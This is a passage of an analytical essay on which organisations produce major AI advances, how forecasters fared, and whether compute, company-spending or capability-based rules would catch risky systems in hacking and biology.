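In 2025, however, Ryan Hill and colleagues found across millions of papers and patents that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. They called this the "pivot penalty". In *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that outsiders can bring fresh ideas but struggle to win recognition. A simpler explanation is that people do worse work on subjects they know less about.

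Feng Shi and James Evans also studied millions of papers and patents, and their 2023 results were more favourable to outsiders. Work was more likely to be among the most cited if it combined ideas or sources in ways that were improbable under a statistical model. Such combinations appeared most often when scientists from one field published their results for readers in a distant one.

These findings can all be true because the studies compared different things. Suppose a company has 100 research problems and its specialists can solve 90 of them with the field's usual methods. An outsider with a different method can solve only 20, but these include three of the ten that the specialists can't solve. The outsider does worse across all 100 problems but better on those ten. InnoCentive's customers mainly posted problems like those ten, whereas Hill and colleagues counted every move a researcher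 made, including the many that led nowhere.

Some AI advances also came where existing methods in the field had nearly stalled, as on the TIMIT benchmark in speech recognition and in work on the zeros of the zeta function. Protein structure prediction was different, because specialists had been making good progress since 2011.

The studies also differ in how far people moved. A biologist who enters a new subfield after a star scientist's death usually comes from a nearby one. The newcomers in Azoulay's study could therefore do well even if moving to a distant field hurts a researcher's work.

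An organisation can move much further from its earlier work than any of its people do. DeepMind went from board games to proteins, but Jumper only went from simulating how proteins fold to predicting their shapes. If the pivot penalty applies to people rather than organisations, hiring somebody like Jumper avoids most of it. That would explain why the table has many organisations that were new to the field but fewer teams made up entirely of newcomers.

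Such teams may have another advantage. Duede and Evans (2021), in *The Social Abduction of Science*, argue that insiders are most likely to notice that something is wrong, because they know what ought to happen, while outsiders are more likely to have come across the idea that explains it. Anyone could have noticed the screen that Wilhelm Röntgen saw glowing near his cathode-ray tube in 1895, but it took a physicist to know that cardboard should have stopped the rays and a magnet should have bent them. Duede and Evans offer this as a theory and do not measure how often discoveries happen this way.

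### Generalists, and specialists who adopt a general method

Many people in these cases are hard to call insiders or outsiders because they kept changing domains. Oriol Vinyals worked on translation, protein structure and weather. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied such people using 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They described each career by how the number of fields F grows with the number of papers N:

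F ∝ N^β

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so ten times as many papers covered about five times as many fields. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist with a β of 0.23, the same increase in papers covered only 1.7 times as many fields.

Lin and colleagues then looked at which papers were *disruptive*, meaning that later researchers cited them instead of the older work they built on. The usual index is

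D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. Teams made up of generalists were more likely than mixed or specialist teams to write papers in the most disruptive 5%, even when their papers drew on the same number of fields. Citing more fields actually went with less disruption. Generalists also published fewer papers, and they have become rarer over the past century.

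This result is a correlation, and perhaps unusually able scientists find it easier to change fields. It is also unclear how the result applies to someone like Vinyals, who worked in different domains but used neural networks in all of them, and so could count as either a generalist or a specialist.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, found across 41 million papers that those combining sources in unusual ways tended to be less disruptive, so a measure of surprising combinations and a measure of disruption will often pick out different papers. They also found that new methods were disruptive more often than new theories, which fits the table, where most of the advances were new methods for old problems. Two of the three authors also worked on the study of generalists, so the two papers are not fully independent.

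Xu and colleagues studied movement in the other direction. They identified 7,106 researchers who had published work involving large language models and compared each researcher's paper of this kind with their most similar earlier paper. The study's "outsiders" come from outside AI, mostly from medicine, psychology and biology, so in the terms used here many are domain insiders who took up a general method.

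The share of these researchers' papers that combined several disciplines rose from 15% to 32%, while the share for AI researchers rose from 19% to 29%. The AI researchers changed their collaborations more, working with a wider range of institutions. A language model classified the papers from their abstracts alone, and the study does not measure the quality of the work. It also leaves out everyone who ignored language models, so it can't show how willing specialists are to change. But it shows thousands of specialists doing what Deng and Yu did in speech recognition and Stockfish's programmers did in chess.

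### The Merck contest

In 2012 the drug company Merck ran a contest that tested a general method applied with very little domain training. Merck supplied 15 datasets on molecules for the contest, which was held on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. For each molecule, entrants received a long list of numbers describing its structure and had to predict how strongly it would act on a biological target.

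George Dahl, who had just helped bring deep networks to speech recognition, won with a team that included Hinton. They entered late, used neural networks, barely adapted the data and had no special knowledge of how the molecules attach to their targets. By the four questions, the people and the organisation were outsiders, the method was general, and the team itself added hardly any domain knowledge.

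In the Merck contest, outsiders made better predictions than the other entrants, but they relied on years of specialist work by Merck's scientists, who had chosen the targets, done the laboratory tests and turned each molecule into numbers. Jeremy Howard, who had won several Kaggle contests, drew a much stronger lesson from such results and told experts that their specialist knowledge was worse than useless. The Merck contest doesn't show this, because nobody gave Dahl's team a chemist's advice to see whether the predictions got worse.

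The Merck contest is also a single case, and people remember it because the winners were outsiders. Merck's researchers later worked with Dahl to test neural networks on more of the company's data, and the networks usually beat the method Merck had been using.

### How a public score lets newcomers in

Dahl's team could enter Merck's contest without first persuading any chemists, because Merck had published the data and the scoring rule, and the best predictions won. AI research had not always worked this way. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the change in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using 45 interviews, archives and a collection of 90,000 papers.

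From the 1960s to the early 1980s, ARPA gave large grants to a few leading laboratories and asked for little in return. Edward Feigenbaum, a beneficiary, recalled that students of the field's founders were "in" and others were out. The founders disagreed about what intelligence was and had no common test that could show who was right. Programme managers sometimes judged a project by how confident the speaker looked and how other researchers in the room reacted.

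After expectations for AI collapsed in the 1980s, a programme manager named Allen Sears proposed that his agency set a task, keep some test data secret and fund whoever scored best. Entrants had to share their methods afterwards. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, Bolt Beranek and Newman's hidden Markov model narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system. Five more teams took part the next year, and the hidden Markov model won easily.

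BBN was no newcomer, since it had built one of the four systems in ARPA's speech programme of the 1970s. The method, however, lacked approval. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, remembered linguists dismissing such models as "dumb engineering". After 1988, linguists could no longer use that opinion to decide who was making progress, even if they still held it.

A benchmark removes several obstacles for newcomers. It defines the problem, so an outsider need not spend years learning which questions matter. It usually comes with data, which may be the most expensive part of the work. It also measures everyone's success in the same way. AlexNet's score on ImageNet, unlike the fate of LeCun's rejected conference paper, did not depend on a reviewer's opinion of neural networks. CASP and InnoCentive also hide entrants' names from the judges. Under these conditions, a star scientist's reputation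 should deter fewer outsiders, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The score has to measure something worthwhile, and in most of these domains specialists had already created one that did. Newcomers therefore did not need the field to approve their methods, but they still relied on its judgement of what counted as a good answer.

Koch and Peterson also argue that benchmarks eventually narrow a field. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best system. A promising method that still scores badly gets little attention, as happened to neural networks in the early 2000s. After 2012, research on deep learning grew very rapidly, while research on other kinds of machine learning did not grow.

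Benchmarks do not remove the need for money either. When larger networks and more data reliably improve scores, rich newcomers are best able to compete. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government. The AlexNet team needed two graphics cards to enter ImageNet. Ten years later, an equally talented university group could still enter most contests, but in many it would have had to start from a model trained by one of these companies.

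## Forecasting who will make the next jump

Of the 21 advances in the comparison table, eight came from organisations new to the domain and four from clear insiders. These figures show how often an advance came from each kind of organisation. To judge a particular company, a forecaster needs to know how likely an organisation of its kind is to make an advance. The table therefore doesn't show that a newcomer is twice as likely as a specialist to make the next jump.

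### From shares to chances

Bayes' theorem turns one probability into the other. For a contest,

P(win | type) = P(type | win) × P(win) ÷ P(type)

where P(type) is the share of entries that come from organisations of that type.

The protein structure contests of 2018 and 2020 make a good example because the losers are on record. About 100 groups entered each contest, so the average entry had a 1% chance of winning. DeepMind entered both, and Microsoft and Tencent entered the second. If they were the only technology companies, they supplied four of about 200 entries, or 2%, and both winners:

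P(win | technology company) = 100% × 1% ÷ 2% = 50%

Technology companies won every time, but half their entries lost. A technology company was still far more likely to win than a university group picked at random.

The 50% estimate is fragile because both wins came from one company, DeepMind, and because it counts only four entries. If we counted every newcomer to the problem, including start-ups and students, and found 20 entries, the chance would fall to 10%. People also study these two contests because of what DeepMind did there. AlQuraishi notes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that one method had very rarely dominated the others so thoroughly, so the average success rate for newcomers across all the contests since 1994 would probably be lower.

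Small numbers are a problem for the whole record. It covers nine domains, and in six of them an organisation clearly new to the field made at least one of the advances. The exceptions are speech, translation and poker. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a true rate from a small sample, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 6/9, n = 9 and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the interval runs from 35% to 88%. With 90 domains and the same share, it would still run from 56% to 76%. The formula also assumes that the domains are independent and a random sample. Neither is true, so the real uncertainty is larger.

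Even such a vague figure can help estimate one organisation's chance of making the next jump. A rough starting estimate is its type's share of past jumps divided by the number of serious contenders of that type. Suppose newcomers make two-thirds of jumps, and four newcomers and 100 specialist groups are working on a problem. Each newcomer then starts with about a 17% chance and each specialist group with 0.3%. If newcomers make only 35% of jumps, each still starts with a 9% chance, about 13 times that of a specialist group. A newcomer can therefore deserve individual attention even when the next jump is more likely to come from a specialist group. The best specialist groups also deserve a higher estimate than the average one. Yang Zhang's laboratory, for example, was seen as a stronger contender than a first-year student's program.

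DeepMind made or shared the newcomers' advances in four of the six domains. A forecaster who followed that one company would have done better than one who followed newcomers in general.

### Guessing DeepMind's next target

After the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi tried to work out which problems DeepMind would choose next, so that academics could avoid being badly beaten within two years. He thought the company looked for four things: a chance to attract wide attention, a clear objective with a score, a problem whose main difficulty was machine learning, and plenty of data that covered the whole problem. He then considered the likely targets in biology.

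| Problem | What AlQuraishi expected | What DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Complexes of several proteins | The first and most obvious target | AlphaFold-Multimer, 2021 |
| Proteins binding to DNA | DeepMind might well try | AlphaFold 3, 2024 |
| Proteins binding to small molecules, such as drugs | A serious attempt at parts of the problem, possibly in secret | AlphaFold 3, 2024, then a private successor in 2026 |
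| What a protein does | Less attractive, because the problem is poorly defined | AlphaMissense, 2023, which predicts only whether a mutation is likely to cause disease |
| How a protein folds over time | No advance like AlphaFold 2 within five years | None by the end of 2025 |

This is an excellent record, although the first row was easy to forecast because DeepMind had said repeatedly that complexes came next. AlQuraishi was worse at judging how hard the targets would be. He predicted that moving from single proteins to complexes would be easier than developing AlphaFold 2 had been, but complexes were still hard to predict in 2024.

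AlQuraishi's criteria also work outside biology, where he made no predictions about DeepMind. Weather forecasting had a clear score, decades of data and obvious public interest, and DeepMind published GraphCast in 2022. AlQuraishi had come close to naming weather forecasting when he suggested that others might copy DeepMind's way of working in climate science.

Mathematics fits the data criterion less well because formal proofs were scarce. DeepMind relied on automatically checked examples instead. In 2022 it trained a program in a simulator to control the hot plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor. The criterion should therefore also cover fields that have little data but do have a simulator or an automatic checker.

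DeepMind's four criteria describe which problems it takes on, but they are less useful for predicting whether it will succeed. As AlQuraishi points out, outsiders hear only about "a single distilled and beautified result" and never learn what DeepMind tried and abandoned, so they can't know how many problems met all four criteria and still went unsolved.

### The argument over AlphaGo

Even a forecaster who knows the next target has to judge whether one team could get far ahead of the others. Much of the debate about this has been about AlphaGo.

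Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, thinks that a few insights can produce abrupt gains. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained very little that was new to AI and still broke the trend in Go. An earlier program with 19 of the 20 crucial ideas, he says, is not necessarily 95% as capable. He was even more impressed by AlphaGo Zero, which discarded everything people knew about Go and quickly became stronger.

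The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one large gain should hardly change anyone's view of how common such gains are, just as one big earthquake hardly changes the estimated frequency of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and Hanson saw no reason to think AI was different. Go is also a narrow task, so a program can improve greatly at it without being good at much else.

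Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning advances in unusually large steps. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. If machine learning did move in unusually large steps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations, but Hanson expected that they would not. He later admitted that the test might be flawed, because citations might depend only on a paper's rank within its field, and all fields would then look alike however uneven their progress.

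Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, expects fairly smooth progress in AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains his reasoning. Most technologies combine many small innovations and work tolerably without some of them, so if one group can do something well in a year, another can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Leaps happen when few people are trying, as in early aviation, or when nothing works until every part is in place, as with the atomic bomb. Neither condition seems likely in a field where companies are investing heavily.

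These views lead to different predictions about who will be in front. If Yudkowsky is right, the next leader could be a small team with an idea that its rivals lack, which is very hard to forecast. If Hanson is right, one team may be far ahead in a narrow task while many are close together in AI as a whole. If Christiano is right, the leader in a crowded field will probably be someone already near the front, and surprises will come in neglected fields.

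Before 2014, Go was a neglected problem and most programs had one or two developers, so AlphaGo fits Christiano's view well. AlphaFold 2 is harder for him to explain because hundreds of researchers were working on protein structure. But they had little computing power and few professional engineers, so even that field was short of investment by a technology company's standards.

Issawiki also asks whether progress was sudden inside DeepMind. In the company's tests, versions of AlphaGo without one of its main components were weaker than the complete program but still stronger than the best rival. Intermediate steps were therefore possible, but DeepMind made these versions by removing parts from the finished program and may never have passed through them while developing it.

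The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence than Go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argued that AlphaZero alone barely raised the expected rate of sudden gains, but that the expected rate would be higher if recent AI had produced a substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function meets both conditions. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Together, these results look a lot like the run of large gains Hanson described.

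These results support Yudkowsky's view about the size of the steps within a domain. They give less support to his idea of a single team pulling away, because OpenAI solved one of the two Millennium problems and a mathematician at Anthropic solved the other. Two companies with similar general models can take turns producing enormous advances without either gaining a long lead.

### Can a small newcomer still surprise?

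A small team with a clever idea can pull ahead only if the idea works without much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied which ideas made language models cheaper to train between 2012 and 2023. They compare methods by the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs C, the new one needs

C ÷ f(C)

where f(C) is the gain. Earlier estimates treated the gain as one number for everybody, but it can grow with the size of the training run.

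Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the standard network for text before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the researchers used more compute. They extrapolated this pattern to the large training runs of 2023:

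| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Smaller improvements combined | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

In a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. A large company thus gained about 170 times as much from new methods as a very small group did.

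These figures are rough because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope would change the extrapolation a lot. The total is well below an earlier estimate of 22,000 times, perhaps because Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data. Their study does not cover the recent progress in training models to reason.

Both large changes came from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the better balance, which few universities could have afforded. But the Transformer set its translation record with only eight graphics processors, so a small group could have discovered it, though that group would have gained much less from it than Google did. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea of this kind can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so its inventors may not realise how important it is.

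DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to show that small newcomers could still catch the leaders off guard, was small only compared with its American rivals. The head of a hedge fund founded it in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 was *open-weight*, meaning that anyone could download it. A week later the chip company NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors had noticed that DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at under $6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and the hedge fund had bought about 10,000 of NVIDIA's chips before the United States restricted their export.

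It was also behind them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
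| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Anyone following the scores also had some warning. On a combined measure in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, DeepSeek's V3 had scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek surprised people by coming so close to OpenAI so cheaply, which is different from making a jump.

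By 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Money is clearly not enough to keep a company at the frontier, since Moonshot, a start-up founded in 2023, was about three months ahead of one of the richest companies in the world.

Other measures put the gap at about three months or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores probably understate the gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

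How much it matters to get a strong model a few months late depends on the domain. A translation specialist loses little by the delay, and Alibaba's small Lumen nearly tied with Gemini. The delay matters more in mathematics, because only one team can be first to prove a theorem. OpenAI worked through 4,000 problems with a model that nobody else could use, and by the time a newcomer downloads an equally good model a few months later, the easiest ones will already be solved.

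In the Interconnects newsletter post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories may pull further ahead by training on feedback from their users. He expects open models to spread in repetitive business tasks, which would increase investment in efficient, domain-specific models. Small newcomers would then be more likely to produce cheap specialised systems than the next large jump.

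### Who predicts AI progress well?

Forecasters have had far more practice at predicting what AI will do than who will do it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others *superforecasters*, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

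Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks. Knowing a domain also did little to help people predict what AI would do in it. In a separate study by the institute, most biosecurity experts thought AI would not cross a critical threshold until 2030, although it had already done so in early 2025. AlQuraishi made a similar mistake about protein structure, as did Coulom about Go.

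*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more recent forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public again underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

| Who made the forecast | Question | Forecast | Result |
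|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve an open problem of the Millennium kind? | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

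Todd had expected fast progress and chose which forecasts to discuss, but he admits his own misses, including giving a Millennium-type solution by the end of 2027 a 7% chance. He blames two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

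Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked for forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark but fairly close on most others. Their FrontierMath forecast was higher than Todd's, even though his was for a full year later, so a short horizon does not fully explain their success.

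Forecasts of the distant future still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI in 2027 that an AI company would prefer to its entire human research staff. This milestone is narrower, but the gap is still large. They brought their forecasts forward in November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Even the most bullish of them had given that speedup an even chance of happening before 2029.

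These records are useful for judging when an advance might come, but they contain almost no evidence about who will make it, because hardly anyone has asked forecasters to name the organisation and then checked their answers. AlQuraishi's list of targets is a rare exception, and it concerned a single company.

### Signs to look for

| Indicator | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The problem has a clear score and plenty of room for improvement. | Most of the advances came on problems of this kind. | Many such problems go years without a jump. |
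| Data, a simulator or an automatic checker is available. | Learned weather models used ERA5, AlphaZero used self-play and AlphaProof used Lean. | A company may have private data that outsiders know nothing about. |
| Few well-funded teams are working on it. | Most Go programs had one or two authors before DeepMind arrived. | Protein structure had hundreds of researchers, and AlphaFold 2 still won easily. |
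| A rich laboratory hires people who know the domain. | Silver, Huang, Jumper and Alpöge all fit this pattern. | Nobody has counted the hires that led to nothing. |
| A newcomer improves much faster than the field at its first attempt. | AlphaFold did this in 2018, two years before its much larger gain. | This is one case, and newcomers may use up their best ideas at once. |
| A company has a stronger general model than anyone else. | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from a model that it had not released. | Outsiders cannot see private models, and rivals may be only months behind. |

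## Where monitoring should focus

A forecaster can assign probabilities to a hundred candidates, but a government or outside evaluator has few inspectors and must choose what to monitor. It could monitor training compute, the companies that spend the most on AI, specialised tools in dangerous fields, or public test scores.

### Training compute

Most laws on advanced AI impose duties on developers once a model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, passes a fixed threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this approach is attractive because models with more training compute are usually more capable than others of the same type. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and large training runs cost so much that a high threshold spares small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large runs need scarce chips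 and electricity, which regulators can trace to see who is building the next large model and roughly predict how capable it will be.

| Law | Compute test | Company test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
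| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", so its developer must test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this classification, and the European Commission can add smaller models that have such capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California has promised only to reconsider its definitions every year.

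The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a *foundation model* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

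The original test in New York's law was whether the compute for a model had cost more than $100 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that legislators agreed to replace this with a revenue test like California's. The governor signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models.

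Congress could still override the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have done so. By December the three most serious federal bills all left stronger state laws in place, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a remarkable political shift.

### Testing the thresholds on past systems

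Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many older systems. The estimate for AlphaFold 2 is easy to reproduce:

compute = processors × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

DeepMind trained the program on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, or 950,000 seconds. Each core could perform about 6.15 × 10¹³ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, training took 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

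| System | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's and New York's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 3.0 × 10²¹ | No, by a factor of 3,300 | No |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3.4 × 10²³ | No, by a factor of 29 | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

AlphaFold 2 falls so far below the compute thresholds that how a law counts compute hardly matters. Even if DeepMind's experiments used 30 times as much compute as the final training run, the total would still be about a hundredth of the European threshold. The counting method matters more for AlphaGo Zero, which used nearly all its compute to generate practice games. A law that excluded compute used to produce training data would put it even further below the thresholds.

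A lower threshold would not have brought AlphaGo Zero or AlphaFold 2 under any of the three laws, because the laws apply only to general models and each system could do only one task.

Neither program was dangerous, so a law that ignored them would have made nobody less safe. But they show that a narrow system can surpass a whole field with a tiny fraction of the compute specified in legal thresholds. If the next such system designs viruses instead of predicting protein shapes, these thresholds will probably miss it.

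### Regulating companies instead of models

In the 2025 paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulators should pay attention to companies. They suggest covering any company whose yearly spending on general AI research exceeds a set amount, for example $1 billion. A covered company would have to account for everything risky it does, whichever model is involved.

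Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds mainly because they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had just released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many larger models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

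Compute is also becoming harder to count. If a developer uses one model to write training examples for another, or restarts a failed training run from a saved copy, regulators must decide whether the extra compute counts, and each state may decide differently. The question is harder if a company uses a large model, which the law covers, to find a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a small but equally capable model. The small model would be below the threshold, although its abilities derive from a model above it.

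A law could instead cover models that show dangerous abilities. But developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, and for now the public depends on developers to find them.

A rule that applies to the whole company can deal with dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a company may fail to protect an important algorithm from spies, hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

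DeepMind's moves from Go to proteins and then to weather support this argument, because a regulator already inspecting the company would have had a chance to learn about each project in advance.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one. They add that such a trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they maintain that the leading companies would still need special oversight. In SB 53, California's legislature similarly found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another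 law.

Another gap in their sample wording is that it counts only research meant to produce models with a wide range of intellectual abilities. A company that built only biological tools would fall outside it, however much it spent. Even Isomorphic Labs might not be covered in its own right.

Defenders of compute thresholds can also reply that spending is no better a guide to danger. A billion dollars may buy a careful research programme or a wasteful one. Regulators can see chips and power stations from outside, but they learn what a company spends only from its accounts. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was spending $1 billion a year when it released R1.

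The two tests are easy to combine, and California has done so by requiring both. This reduces the burden on small companies, but it cannot cover any company that the compute test misses, since revenue matters only once a company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A law that applied when *either* test was met would cover more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention this option.

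The White House is already focusing its oversight on companies. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is also discussing a more permanent arrangement, a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would come to control the body.

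### Hacking: a general model made the jump

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos Preview is a general language model, so someone monitoring only specialised hacking tools would not have anticipated this ability.

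Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's skill at finding a weakness in a program from skill at *exploiting* it, which means working out how to use it to take control. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

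It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed over three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

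By AI Impacts' measure, seven months is a jump of 0.6 years, far below the ten-year threshold. Anthropic was still alarmed enough by it to hold the model back. In a dangerous field, a small lead can matter if it makes a model able to complete an attack, and a regulator who waits for ten-year jumps will miss such advances. The British government's AI Security Institute found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was the only model to finish one of the institute's two simulations, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

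Anthropic was a large frontier developer under California's law, so the law covered the company that made the advance. But a summary every three months is slow, because a model could make most of a seven-month gain between summaries.

### Biology: specialised tools and general models

The case for monitoring specialised tools is strongest in biology. Programs that design proteins or whole genomes need far less compute than chatbots, and university groups often publish them for anyone to download. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss nearly all of them, and so would a spending threshold of $1 billion.

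In a 2025 index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 biological AI tools by how useful each would be to somebody planning an attack and how easily that person could obtain and use it. They placed 13 in the group most in need of action, and most of those were fully open. This kind of index suits a field where a student may write the next important program, because it is based on what a tool can do, such as redesign a toxin or alter how a virus infects cells, rather than on the tool's size or its maker's wealth.

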